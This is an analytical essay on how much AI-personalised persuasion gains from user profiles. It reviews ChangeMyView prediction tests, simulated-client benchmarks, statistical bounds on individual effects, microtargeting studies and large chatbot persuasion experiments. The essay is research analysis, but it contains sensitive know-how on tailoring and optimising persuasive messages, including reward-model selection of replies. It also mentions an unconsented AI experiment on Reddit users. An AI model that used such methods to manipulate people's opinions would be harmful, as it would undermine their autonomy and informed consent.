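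Which records were useful also depended on the predictor. The researchers compared how pairs of predictors ranked the same person's records by usefulness, and found correlations between −0.005 and 0.083. If a record were useful because it reveals what moves the person, it should help any competent predictor. The lack of agreement suggests that a profile works partly by correcting one model's biases, such as a tendency to answer yes. Noise in the scores could also produce low correlations, but when the researchers scored the records more times with GPT-4o-mini, at most 8% of the resulting training labels changed.

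### What a missing delta means

A delta is a poor measure of a message's effect, so low agreement with the deltas does not prove that people's reactions are unpredictable. Freeborn and colleagues point out in *Change My View?* (2026) that only the poster awards the delta, and that a yes-or-no mark almost certainly misses smaller changes of opinion. For example, a reply that moved Anna from 25 to 33 might not receive a delta.

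Posters also choose what they read. A reply may lack a delta because the poster went to bed, or because someone else made the same point earlier. Chen and colleagues also count a direct reply as unsuccessful even if it persuaded the poster after a few more exchanges.

A rough calculation shows how much of the disagreement such accidents could explain. Imagine a perfect forecaster who knows whether each reply would have changed the poster's mind if the poster had read it with fresh eyes. If 30% of the unsuccessful replies would have worked, the forecaster says yes to those as well as to every successful reply, and his kappa is 0.70. For his kappa to fall to GPT-5.5's 0.178, 82% of the unsuccessful replies would have to be ones that would have worked. That is hard to believe, so unread replies alone can't account for the result. But some posters may also give deltas out of politeness, and others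 may have been moved by things in their lives that no model could see. The highest possible kappa is unknown, because nobody can measure retest agreement by showing a poster the same reply for the first time twice.

No one assigned the replies at random, either. People on the forum adapt their arguments to what the poster wrote, much like the persuaders who knew what their friends cared about. A model that recognises successful replies in these data could therefore still mispredict how other people would respond to them.

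Success can also be predictable for reasons unrelated to the individual. *A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection* (2025) has a language model rate arguments from the forum on qualities such as interest and shareability, and uses these ratings to predict which arguments succeed. A system like this can learn what makes an argument good in general. To tailor a message to Anna, it would also have to predict when a generally weaker argument would work better on her.

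### Predicting shifts measured in experiments

Experiments can measure opinions on a finer scale than a delta and make sure people see the message. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain talk with GPT-4o about an everyday question, such as whether to start investing. They randomly assigned each person to one of six versions of the assistant. The versions differed in whether the assistant had a hidden aim, whether that aim was harmful or benign, and whether it had a profile of the person. Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

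Language models then predicted how far each participant had shifted, with and without personal information about them. The predictions correlated with the real shifts at about 0.3 to 0.5. Some models consistently overestimated the shifts, and others consistently underestimated them.

This looks much better than the results from ChangeMyView, but a model can reach such a correlation without any information about how individuals differ in their reactions. Suppose a conversation raises everyone's opinion by exactly 5 points. People's settled opinions have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each rating also contains random error with a standard deviation of 10. Someone whose first rating was too low by chance will tend to rise by more than 5 points on the second. A forecaster who sees only the first ratings and predicts larger rises for people who started lower will get a correlation of 0.32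 with the measured shifts, even though everyone's actual opinion changed by the same amount.

The six versions of the assistant also make some predictions easy. An assistant with a harmful aim and one with a benign aim may push people in opposite directions, and a model that recognises the direction will do better than chance, even if it knows only the average effects. Shen and colleagues' result shows that shifts are partly predictable, but not that a model could have chosen a better conversation for a given participant.

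In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) compared how 341 people changed their opinions with how their "digital twins" did. Each twin was a language model given one person's demographic facts and personality scores. The people rated statements about immigration or oil and fuel, saw other participants' ratings and reasons, and could then revise their own ratings. The twins, built with twelve openly available models, went through the same steps. A twin's change of opinion correlated only weakly with that of the person it represented. In eleven of the twelve models, the twins also followed the opinions they were shown more closely than people did.

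Part of this failure began before the twins saw anyone else's opinion. Their first ratings correlated with people's own at 0.31 at most. A twin that starts at 0 when the real person started at 4 will move in the wrong direction if both move towards opinions in between. Testing the twins from people's real first ratings would separate errors in the starting point from errors in the reaction.

### Persuading a simulated client

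Developers who want to test personalised persuasion cheaply can replace the recipient with a language model. *Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests how well ten models persuade simulated clients in debates, psychological counselling and everyday requests. DeepSeek-v3.2 plays each client from a written profile, which the persuading model does not normally receive. After three rounds of conversation, DeepSeek-v3.2 also rates the persuader's influence on the client on a 9-point scale. Giving persuaders the client's profile raised their influence scores by 18% on average, while giving them a different client's profile raised scores only a little.

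The comparison shows that the persuaders can use correct information about a client. But a simulated client's profile also contains the instructions that determine how the client behaves. If the profile describes the client as "results-oriented", DeepSeek has been told to act like someone who responds to results, and a persuader who reads it knows what to offer. A real person described the same way may not react as the description implies, because she may be results-oriented at work but sentimental about taxes.

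The persuader and the simulated client may also share a mistaken idea of what is persuasive. Models agree with each other about which replies succeed more than they agree with people, so an argument could win over a simulated client for reasons that would not persuade Anna.

Han and colleagues checked their method against real ChangeMyView discussions, where the judge's scores predicted the deltas with an AUC of 0.96. But these discussions included the poster's last response, which makes a change of mind easy to detect. When the researchers had the simulated client write this response instead, the AUC fell to 0.67, compared with 0.61 for a client without a profile. The second test is the one that matters for prediction, and its result is close to the Seoul system's with Llama-3.3-70B.

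They also had five people hold 50 conversations with a persuading model and compared these with conversations between the model and simulated versions of the same people. The judge's scores for influence in the real and simulated conversations had a correlation of 0.45. This is weak evidence that the simulation captured the individuals, because there were only five of them and views on some topics may be easier to change than views on others.

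Changing the simulator can change which persuader looks best. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated client that keeps track of several connected beliefs. For the claim that social media make people stupid, one such belief might be that short videos reduce attention spans. A language model splits each message into points. Each point raises or lowers the probability of the beliefs it concerns, and the change spreads to the main claim. An ordinary simulated client moved towards the position of a deliberately naive persuader, while the client with connected beliefs moved slightly away from it. The ranking of leading models as persuaders also differed between the two kinds of client.

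GPT-5.4, acting as a judge, scored this client's conversations and belief changes 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real people and 65 for the ordinary client. But a client can behave like a plausible person without behaving like Anna, because real people varied a great deal in these conversations. When Moore and colleagues sorted 84 participants by how their opinions developed, 44 had barely changed their opinions by the end, and the other 40 had changed theirs by about 44 points on average. Each person took part in only one conversation, so the data can't show whether a different argument would have changed the same people's opinions.

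### How to test the predictions without seeing individual effects

Random assignment can show whether a model's predictions help to choose messages, even though the effect on each individual can't be observed. For each participant, the model first recommends one of two op-eds on the flat tax, one about fairness and the other about the deficit. The researchers then ignore the recommendations and assign the op-eds at random, so about half of the participants receive the one the model recommended. If their opinions move further on average than those of the other participants, the model's recommendations were better than the opposite choices.

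None of the studies above tested recommendations in this way. Shen and colleagues came closest. They assigned conversations at random and had models predict individual shifts, but did not have the models recommend a conversation for each person.

The test also needs a comparison with the best generic message. Suppose the model recommends the fairness op-ed to half of the participants and the deficit op-ed to the other half, with these invented effects:

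| | Fairness op-ed | Deficit op-ed |
|---|---|---|
| People for whom the model recommends fairness | 6 | 3 |
| People for whom the model recommends the deficit | 4 | 5 |

The model has correctly identified the better op-ed for both groups. Participants who receive the recommended op-ed move by 5.5 points on average, and those who receive the other one move by 3.5. This 2-point difference overstates the benefit of the profile, which would add only half a point, because a campaign could move people by 5 points without profiling anyone if it sent everybody the fairness op-ed.

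## How much a perfect model of individual differences could add

In the example of the fairness and deficit op-eds, every recommendation was correct and the profile still added only half a point. If people within each group react alike, even a perfect model could not add more. The four effects average 4.5 points. The fairness op-ed does half a point better than that overall, and the deficit op-ed half a point worse. Apart from this, each op-ed gains one point with the people for whom the model recommends it and loses one point with the others. Any individual effect can be split up in this way:

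individual effect = average effect of the message + how movable the person is + fit

The *fit* is what remains after the other two terms are subtracted, which here is one point. Only the fit gives a persuader a reason to send different people different messages, so perfect knowledge of individual effects helps only to the extent that the fit varies.

### What an experiment reveals about the spread of effects

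Suppose researchers randomly give Paul's op-ed to half of a large group, and answers about the flat tax have a standard deviation of 30 points both among those who read it and among those who did not. It is tempting to conclude that the op-ed moved everyone by the same amount, since it left the spread unchanged. The data allow this, but they also allow very different effects. If σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations with and without the op-ed, then

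Var[Y(1) − Y(0)] = σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀

where ρ is the correlation between the two opinions that each person would hold. An experiment measures σ₁ and σ₀ but shows each person's opinion in only one condition. As Ding, Feller and Miratrix (2016), in *Decomposing Treatment Effect Variation*, point out, researchers therefore cannot identify the part of the formula that depends on this correlation.

The standard deviation of individual effects ranges from the difference between σ₁ and σ₀, if ρ is 1, to their sum, if ρ is −1. If σ₁ and σ₀ are both 30 points, it can be anywhere from 0 to 60. The upper end is absurd for an op-ed, because the keenest supporters of the flat tax would have to become its firmest opponents and vice versa. But plausible values of ρ still give quite different results. The standard deviation is 3 points if ρ is 0.995 and 6 points if ρ is 0.98, and few people would claim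 to know which of these is right.

Researchers can sometimes get a narrower range from the full distribution of answers. Suppose five people would answer 10, 10, 10, 10 and 60 without the op-ed, and the same five numbers appear with it. The standard deviation is 20 in both conditions, so the formula allows the effects a standard deviation of up to 40. But the effects vary most when the highest answer in one condition is paired with the lowest in the other. One person then falls from 60 to 10, another rises from 10 to 60, and three don't change, which gives a standard deviation of about 32. *Sharp bounds on the variance in randomized experiments* (2014) uses this pairing and the opposite one, highest with highest, to find the limits for any pair of distributions.

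The same reasoning applies to a yes-or-no question. If 30% of people support the flat tax without the op-ed and 40% support it with the op-ed, the op-ed must have won over at least 10%. It could have won over as many as 40% if it also drove away all the original supporters. *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* (2024) gives the best possible limits of this kind on the share of people for whom the effect is below any chosen size. *Sharp Design-based Inference for Quantiles of Individual Treatment Effects* (2026) shows that researchers need more data or more assumptions to improve such a limit, because some population with exactly the same two distributions of answers reaches it.

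### Asking people first

The most useful extra data is each person's answer before the message. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had chatbots talk with voters before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot that argued for one of two candidates. The 2,306 Americans rated their preference from 0 (Kamala Harris) to 100 (Donald Trump) before and after the conversation.

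Judging by the published regression, the later ratings had a standard deviation of about 43 points. If we knew only that, the difference between the two conversations' effects on a person could vary across people with a standard deviation of up to about 85 points. But the earlier rating and the assigned conversation together account for 93.8% of the variance in the later rating. That leaves an unexplained standard deviation of only about 10.6 points, which lowers the upper limit to about 21.

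The upper limit is lower still if the small random variation in people's ratings is unrelated to how far a conversation moves them. The unexplained variance is then the variance of that random variation plus the variance of the differences in effects that the earlier rating does not predict, so neither part can have a standard deviation much above 10.6 points. If the random variation had a standard deviation of 10 points, which is an invented figure, those differences in effects would have one of about 3.5. They would also include differences in how movable people are.

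### The gain from choosing among N messages

Suppose a persuader has N messages that work equally well on people in general, so any of them could serve as the generic message. But their effects on Anna differ, with a standard deviation of *s* points. A user model predicts each message's effect on her, and the persuader sends the one with the highest prediction.

The expected gain over a generic message follows in three steps:

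1. If the predictions follow a bell curve, the highest of N will on average be m(N) standard deviations above their mean. Here m(N) is the expected maximum of N independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is about 1.54 for 10 draws and 3.24 for 1,000.
2. If predicted and true effects have a correlation of *r*, a message whose prediction is one standard deviation above the mean will on average have a true effect that is *r* standard deviations above the mean.
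3. One standard deviation of true effects is *s* points, so

gain = r × s × m(N)

The correlation *r* in this formula is across different messages for the same person. A model that predicts only which people are easily moved can have a high correlation across people and still have an *r* of zero. The ChangeMyView tests did not measure *r* directly, but GPT-5.5 correctly told good replies from bad ones 59% of the time, which suggests that *r* is low.

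With *s* set to 3 points, the third column below follows directly from the formula.

| Number of messages | r | Gain if all messages are equally good on average | Gain if they also differ in general quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.9 pp | 0.1 pp |
| 10 | 1 | 4.6 pp | 1.9 pp |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 1.9 pp | 0.2 pp |
| 1,000 | 1 | 9.7 pp | 4.0 pp |

The assumption that all messages are equally good favours tailoring, and it is probably wrong. In *What's at stake in political messaging?*, Hewitt (2022) used large randomised survey experiments and found that campaign messages had minimal effects on average, but that one message could be many times more effective than another with the same goal. The last column therefore assumes that the messages' average effects also have a standard deviation, *q*, of 3 points and that the persuader knows these averages. Sending everyone the message with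 the highest average effect then gains q × m(N) over a random message. Using both the averages and the predictions for Anna to choose her message gains √(q² + r²s²) × m(N), so tailoring adds only the difference between these two gains.

This reduces the gain by more than half for a perfect model and nearly eliminates it for a model with an *r* of 0.2, because such a weak prediction about Anna rarely justifies giving up the message that works best on average. A persuader who ignored the averages and followed only the weak predictions would do worse than one without a profile.

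### Searching thousands of messages against a simulated person

A language model can write 1,000 messages for Anna and try each one on a simulated Anna with very little compute. But going from 10 messages to 1,000 only roughly doubles m(N), and a developer would gain as much by trying only ten messages and raising *r* from 0.2 to 0.42. Going on to a million messages raises m(N) only to about 4.9. The benefit of searching is even smaller if the messages resemble each other, since 1,000 rewordings of ten arguments are not 1,000 independent draws.

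The search also makes the simulator's estimate of the winning message's effect far too high. Suppose the simulated effect of each message is its true effect on Anna plus an independent error. With a true standard deviation of 3 points and an *r* of 0.2, the simulated effects have a standard deviation of 15 points. The best of 1,000 messages will then appear to be about 49 points better than average, but it is really only 1.9 points better. Most of the apparent advantage comes from picking a message whose effect the simulator happened to overestimate. A persuader who lowers the estimate to correct for this is no worse off for having searched, as long as the errors follow the pattern assumed here.

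Searching through more messages can leave a persuader worse off if the simulator has a specific flaw. Suppose a much better simulator has an *r* of 0.7 on ordinary messages but adds 30 points to the simulated effect of any message containing clumsy flattery, as one in a hundred does. The flattery puts the real Anna off, and she moves 5 points less than she otherwise would. A search of ten messages has only a 10% chance of including one with flattery, so it still gains about 2.4 points on average. A search of 1,000 messages will include about ten with flattery, and the simulator will almost certainly rank one of them highest. The longer search leaves the persuader nearly 2 points worse off than if he had sent a message at random.

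A small flaw in a simulator that matters little when someone compares a few messages can therefore ruin a search through thousands. Testing a shortlist on real people protects against this, but such testing is much harder when the message is for Anna alone, because seeing one message may change how she responds to the next. Testing the messages on people like her works only if they share whatever makes a message suit her.

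### Measured differences between groups

Political scientists have mostly studied the size of *s* by comparing groups. Most scholars agree that microtargeting can persuade, according to *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. But Coppock argues that groups move roughly in parallel, and if they did so exactly, knowing which group Anna belongs to would never change which message to send her.

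In *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting*, Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) tested whether such knowledge helps. According to MIT News, they randomly showed over 23,000 people either basic information or one of many video advertisements for an immigration bill or a universal basic income. They used these data to train a model that matched advertisements to people. They then showed over 5,000 new participants the advertisement that had worked best overall, a random one, or the one the model chose using one to four of their characteristics.

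Targeting on one characteristic, such as party, was up to 70% more effective than showing everyone the best single advertisement, but using more characteristics added nothing. The advantage differed substantially between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment about a less common type of campaign.

A gain of 70% is hard to reconcile with everyone moving in the same direction by similar amounts. Suppose the characteristic divides people into two equal groups, and the best single advertisement moves them by 3 points on average. Targeting then moves them by 5.1 points. Neither of the two targeted advertisements can average more than 3 points across both groups, because 3 is the average for the best single advertisement. So the targeted advertisements can move the groups they were not meant for by at most 0.9 points on average. Both groups may still move in the same direction,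 but not by similar amounts. Either the effects of these advertisements varied more between people than those of the messages in Coppock's experiments, or chance inflated the estimate. The university's account gives no margin of error. It also leaves out the absolute effects, so the gain could be small in percentage points.

Further characteristics didn't help, perhaps because people who share the most useful characteristic differ little in which advertisement suits them, or because the researchers had too little data to tell. If there were 20 advertisements per policy, each would have had about 575 viewers. Four yes-or-no characteristics would divide these viewers into 16 types of about 36 people. With answers that vary by 25 points, the average for each type would be uncertain by about 4 points, more than the differences the model was meant to detect. Pooling similar types can reduce this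 uncertainty, but it requires assuming that they react alike.

In *Does Microtargeting Work?*, Jacobs-Harukawa (2021) reports a much larger gain for one group. He showed participants one of five advertisements against Joe Biden during the 2020 election campaign and trained a model on people who had seen a random one. Among people who supported neither party and had not yet voted, the advertisements chosen by the model raised dislike of Biden by 8.7 percentage points more than random ones. There was no significant average effect on partisans. Because the comparison was with random advertisements, the model could have gained something by avoiding weak ones. Even so, the selection formula implies that a gain of 8.7 points from five advertisements requires their effects to have a standard deviation of at least 7.5 points, even with perfect predictions. That would be remarkable, since Jacobs-Harukawa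 says most research finds the effects of political advertising to be small and uniform. The estimate could easily be too high by chance because it comes from one subgroup.

Theories about which arguments suit which groups have also had little success in tests. Hewitt tested ideas including moral reframing, which means putting an argument in terms of the values a group is supposed to hold. He found that the predicted differences between groups were unreliable and varied from issue to issue. Argyle and colleagues found no evidence that customised messages were more persuasive than a single generic one.

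### Who responded to the chatbots

Lin and colleagues' chatbots could adapt to what each participant wrote, so people's reactions to them might have varied more than reactions to a fixed advertisement. The table shows the average difference between the two chatbots' effects on people's candidate preferences, and how much this difference changed with each standard deviation of earlier preference. The figures for Canada and Poland are for the standard version of the chatbot.

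| | Average difference between the two conversations | Change per standard deviation of earlier preference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.9 pp | 0.8 pp (0.0 to 1.5) |
| Canada | 10.0 pp | 1.1 pp (−1.5 to 3.7) |
| Poland | 9.9 pp | 2.1 pp (−1.3 to 5.6) |

Opposite differences can cancel out in these figures, which can make people seem to move in parallel when they don't. In the United States, when a chatbot argued for one candidate, it mostly changed the preferences of people who favoured the other. A Trump supporter might move 3 points when the chatbot argued for Harris and not at all when it argued for Trump, and a Harris supporter might do the reverse. The difference between the two conversations would be 3 points for both people, although they reacted differently to each one.

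The conversations affected Harris supporters' voting intentions much more when the supporters weren't already certain to vote. Among those who had put their chance of voting below 100%, the chance was 5.2 points higher after the pro-Harris conversation than after the pro-Trump one. Among those who had said 100%, the difference was 0.5 points. A campaign can use this to decide whom to encourage to vote, but it needs only one survey question to tell the two groups apart.

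Lin and colleagues also used causal forests, the method that Athey and colleagues had applied to student-aid reminders, to look for other traits connected with larger effects on candidate preference. They gave the algorithm 19 facts about each Canadian and 18 about each Pole, including age, religion, ideology and use of AI. The most important trait in Canada was trust in AI, with larger effects on people who trusted it more. In Poland, it was age, with smaller effects on older people.

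Lin and colleagues decided on these exploratory analyses after seeing the results. In Canada, they had only 766 participants for both training and testing, and even a forest trained on 25,000 students had exaggerated how much effects differed. They called a trait important if the algorithm used it more than the average trait, and some traits will almost always meet that standard even if effects do not vary at all. It is unclear why the main trait should differ between the two countries. If trust in AI does matter, knowing how much people trust it would help a campaign decide who should talk to a chatbot, but not which argument the chatbot should use.

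Effects also appeared to differ between policy issues. But participants had chosen the issue that mattered most to them, so these differences could reflect either the arguments or the kinds of people who chose each issue.

### Differences that nobody recorded

All of these studies compare people by traits that researchers recorded. A defender of personalisation can reply that the differences that matter are ones the researchers didn't record, such as Anna's reason for opposing the flat tax. Average opinion can shift almost equally across groups even when such reasons strongly affect how each person responds.

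Suppose half of an audience is liberal and half conservative. For 40% of the liberals and 20% of the conservatives, the main objection is a worry that the rich will gain. An argument about closing loopholes moves people with this worry by 10 points and everyone else by 2. The average effect is then 5.2 points for liberals and 3.6 for conservatives, a difference of only 1.6 points. A second argument, about simplicity, moves everyone by 5 points.

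| How the persuader chooses | Average effect |
|---|---|
| The simplicity argument for everyone | 5.0 pp |
| Loopholes for liberals, simplicity for conservatives | 5.1 pp |
| Loopholes for those worried about the rich, simplicity for the rest | 6.5 pp |

A study that recorded only people's party would correctly find that targeting on party adds almost nothing, but it would not detect the gain from knowing their reasons, which is fifteen times as large.

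Ding and colleagues make the distinction precise. They write each individual effect as

τᵢ = Xᵢβ + εᵢ

where Xᵢ stands for the recorded traits of person i, and β for how strongly effects vary with each trait. Xᵢβ is the *systematic* part of the effect, and εᵢ is the *idiosyncratic* part, which those traits leave unexplained. A randomised experiment gives an unbiased estimate of β, because it reveals how answers depend on the traits both with and without the message. But it can only put limits on how much εᵢ varies.

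These limits can be very wide. In the American chatbot experiment, the systematic part due to earlier candidate preference has a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. The standard deviation of the idiosyncratic part could be anywhere from roughly 0 to 21 points, so earlier preference might explain all of the variation in effects or as little as 0.1% of it. Effects that hardly vary with recorded traits could therefore still vary a lot from person to person.

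Until someone finds the missing traits, the reply is only a possibility. Some of the idiosyncratic variation may come from moods or passing thoughts that leave no trace in anything a model could read. Some of it will be differences in how easily people are persuaded. And because many unrecorded traits are correlated with recorded ones, large differences in fit should often show up at least faintly between groups, as they do between the liberals and conservatives above. But a chatbot can ask people for their reasons, and an assistant that has discussed taxes with Anna may already know hers. Most of the traits in these studies, by contrast, are closer to the demographic facts that also did little to predict survey answers.

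## What happens when the persuader is given a profile

Researchers can measure how much a profile helps a persuader without knowing how much people differ in what persuades them. They give a language model information about a random half of the participants, have it try to persuade everyone, and compare how much opinions change in the two halves. Most of these experiments have found little or no gain from the profile, but a few have found larger gains. The results are hard to compare because the profiles ranged from a few demographic facts to people's own reasons for their views. Some of the best-known figures also come from comparing a tailored message with something other than a generic message from the same model.

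### Demographic profiles and single messages

In an early test, Hackenburg and Margetts put each participant's demographic and political data into GPT-4's prompt and had it write a message on a political issue for that person. The messages were persuasive, but no more so than messages GPT-4 had written without a profile. Adding more attributes or choosing different ones did not help. In a published letter, Teeny and Matz, who had both worked on the more favourable study by Matz and colleagues, warned against concluding that AI cannot improve personalised persuasion. Hackenburg and Margetts agreed and said they expected later experiments to find an advantage.

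Argyle and colleagues ran two experiments in May 2024, with 1,862 and 1,819 Americans. GPT-4 argued against each participant's own view, on immigration in one experiment and on politics in the classroom in the other. Its profile of a participant included age, gender, race, religion, marital status, income, occupation, education, home town, party and ideology. For one group, the prompt told GPT-4 to tailor a message to the participant without openly mentioning these facts. Another group received a generic message. Two other groups had a six-turn conversation with GPT-4, which either argued directly or used motivational interviewing, a counselling technique that helps people find their own reasons to change.

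Most of these treatments moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 points compared with a control group that read or chatted about board games. The exception was motivational interviewing, which had no clear effect on views about immigration. The tailored message was about as persuasive as the generic one, and neither kind of conversation was clearly more persuasive than the generic message. GPT-4 also had the profile in both kinds of conversation, so the effect of tailoring can be measured only by comparing the two single messages.

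The experiments could have missed a modest gain from tailoring. The researchers estimated that the experiments could reliably detect differences of more than about 1.5 points. If a generic message moves people by 3 points, a tailored one would have to be 50% more effective to reach that threshold. Detecting a gain of half a point would take about nine times as many participants.

The tailored and generic messages also made much the same arguments. When Argyle and colleagues had GPT-4o summarise the core argument of each text in one sentence, the summaries overlapped strongly between groups, although the full texts differed. The researchers count this as a strength because no group got better arguments than another. But GPT-4 seems mostly to have given everyone the same arguments in different words, so the experiments hardly tested the value of choosing different arguments for different people.

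### A debate against GPT-4

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* reports the most striking positive figure. People who debated GPT-4 with a profile of them had 81.2% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards. The experiment had 900 Americans each spend about ten minutes debating a question such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. The researchers randomly assigned them a side and an opponent, either GPT-4 or another participant. Some opponents also received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers prompted GPT-4 to use these facts to argue more convincingly. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

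| Opponent | Odds of higher agreement, compared with a human without a profile | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human with a profile | −15.7% | −42.2% to 23.0% |
| GPT-4 without a profile | +21.9% | −16.2% to 77.3% |
| GPT-4 with a profile | +81.2% | 26.0% to 160.7% |

The odds are the chance that a participant ends above a given point on the scale, divided by the chance that they do not. All three rows use a human debater without a profile as the baseline, so the 81.2% combines the effects of replacing the human with GPT-4 and giving GPT-4 a profile. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 shows that giving GPT-4 a profile raises the odds by about 49%.

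The article originally reported this increase as statistically significant (p = 0.04). In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged a calculation error in *Author Correction*. The correct p-value is 0.07, and the 95% interval runs from −2.9% to 127.6%. If half of the people who debate GPT-4 without a profile end up above some point on the scale, the best estimate when GPT-4 has a profile is 60%, but anything from 49% to 69% would be compatible with the data. Salvi and colleagues now say that this comparison alone cannot establish an advantage from personalisation.

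After the correction, the best estimate is still that the profile gave a sizeable gain, but 150 debates for each kind of opponent were too few to measure it precisely. It is also unclear how well the result applies to someone who only reads a message, because participants had to defend their assigned side, and most debates pushed them further towards it. Only GPT-4 with a profile avoided this on average, so part of its advantage may have been that it stopped people from being persuaded by their own arguments.

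The researchers found no meaningful difference in style between GPT-4's texts with and without a profile. They suspect that the profile changed which issues GPT-4 raised, which apparently happened much less in the experiments by Argyle and colleagues. Nobody has tested this explanation.

### Personality profiles, charity appeals and wrong profiles

Other positive results come from psychological profiles. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the debate study, summarises two of them. Matz and colleagues found that ChatGPT's personalised messages were significantly more influential than its non-personalised ones, across different subjects and psychological profiles. Simchon and colleagues had ChatGPT rephrase political advertisements to suit people's personality traits, and found the tailored versions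 slightly more persuasive than generic ones. These results are compatible with the failure of demographic profiles, because a personality trait may predict someone's reaction to a message better than age or education does.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) tested how tailoring affects decisions about money, including when the profile is wrong. Each participant saw six posts from different charities on one page and could divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote three of the posts and people wrote the other three. Each set of three contained a generic post, one tailored to people like the participant, and one tailored to a different kind of person.

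In the first study, with 658 participants, the profile gave age group, gender, political leaning and religiosity. An older, right-leaning, religious man would also see posts written for a young, left-leaning, non-religious woman. The instructions were to adapt the tone, language and message to the audience. In the second study, with 642 participants, the human writers were members of the public who tailored posts to their own demographic group and had a financial incentive to raise as much as possible.

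Caffier and colleagues report a penalty for wrong tailoring in the first study and a gain from correct tailoring in the second. The penalty suggests that the writers used the profile in a way that affected readers. But a wrong profile can hurt an appeal even when a correct one would help little. For example, an appeal that plainly addresses a young woman may put off an older man, even if he would respond equally well to a generic appeal and to one written for him.

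The design may also favour tailoring. The posts shared a budget of ten cents, so a tailored post's gain could partly be money that would otherwise have gone to the generic post beside it. The researchers ran additional analyses to check that the shared budget had not produced their results, but a charity that sends one appeal at a time would still not be presenting two appeals side by side.

Researchers from the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies on ChangeMyView to users who had not consented to an experiment. According to an extended abstract, tailored replies succeeded at a rate of 0.18 and generic ones at 0.17.

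### Half a point in the largest experiment

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), gives by far the most precise estimate. Its three studies had 42,357 British participants, or 76,977 if people who joined more than one study are counted each time. Each participant in the treatment groups talked with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

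Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of using a profile:

- **Prompting.** They added the participant's starting attitude and written reasons for it to the model's prompt.
- **Fine-tuning.** They trained models to imitate about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations from the first study. About half of these came with the person's attitude and reasons and nine further facts, such as age, party and trust in AI.
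- **Reward modelling.** They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would persuade someone most. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and this "reward model" chose one. It had the full profile in about half of its training conversations, and the researchers randomised whether it saw the current participant's profile.

In the table, "open" models are publicly available models that the researchers trained for conversation themselves. "Developer" models, such as GPT-4o, came with their developers' own training.

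| Study and method | Models | Gain from the profile (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1, prompt, ten issues | Open | 0.06 pp (−0.54 to 0.66) |
| Study 1, prompt, ten issues | Developer | −0.06 pp (−0.77 to 0.65) |
| Study 1, prompt, 697 issues | GPT-4o | 0.62 pp (0.23 to 1.01) |
| Study 2, no persuasion training | Open | 0.25 pp (−0.43 to 0.93) |
| Study 2, no persuasion training | Developer | −0.20 pp (−1.55 to 1.16) |
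| Study 2, fine-tuning | Open | 0.02 pp (−0.81 to 0.85) |
| Study 2, reward model | Open | 0.89 pp (0.02 to 1.77) |
| Study 2, fine-tuning and reward model | Open | 0.94 pp (0.06 to 1.81) |
| Study 2, reward model | Developer | 0.78 pp (−0.60 to 2.17) |
| Study 3, no persuasion training | Developer | 0.77 pp (0.12 to 1.42) |
| Study 3, reward model | Developer | 0.35 pp (−0.32 to 1.01) |

The profile added an average of 0.43 points (0.22 to 0.64) across all methods, with more weight given to the more precise estimates. Conversations without a profile moved people by 8.5 points, so the profile made conversations about 5% more effective. The gain is very unlikely to be zero, but an experiment the size of Argyle and colleagues' would usually fail to detect it.

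The same weighting gives a gain of about 0.7 points where a reward model chose the replies and 0.4 points elsewhere. The difference is in the direction expected if models need data on reactions to use a profile well, but it could easily be due to chance.

Participants could still explain during the conversation why they disagreed, even when the model had no profile. If Anna says in her first message that a flat tax would favour the rich, a profile containing the same reason adds little. The 0.43 points therefore measure the value of knowing something about a person in advance, not of responding to what they say. A profile might help more when the persuader can send only one message, although the two single-message tests with demographic profiles found no clear gain.

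The effect of responding to the person is harder to estimate. A 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points, and conversations with it moved them by 2.9 points more. Some of this difference may come from answering individual objections, but a nine-minute conversation also has room for many more arguments than a 200-word message.

### Larger gains from prompts and training

The experiments also measured what other changes to the persuader would add:

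| Change | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Giving the persuader a profile | 0.43 pp (0.22 to 0.64) |
| Ten times as much computation in the model's initial training | 1.59 pp (1.07 to 2.13) |
| A prompt that asks for facts and evidence, instead of a basic one | 2.29 pp (1.84 to 2.75) |
| Fine-tuning open models on persuasive conversations | 0.26 pp (−0.17 to 0.69) |
| A reward model for open models | 2.32 pp (1.89 to 2.75) |
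| A reward model for developer models | 0.63 pp (0.21 to 1.05) |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 pp (2.91 to 4.09) |

The gain from more computation is an average over all models. Among developer models alone, whose later training differed in unknown ways, the gain was only 0.32 points and could have been zero. The two versions of GPT-4o were probably about the same size, so Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the difference between them to OpenAI's later training. That difference was about eight times the gain from a profile.

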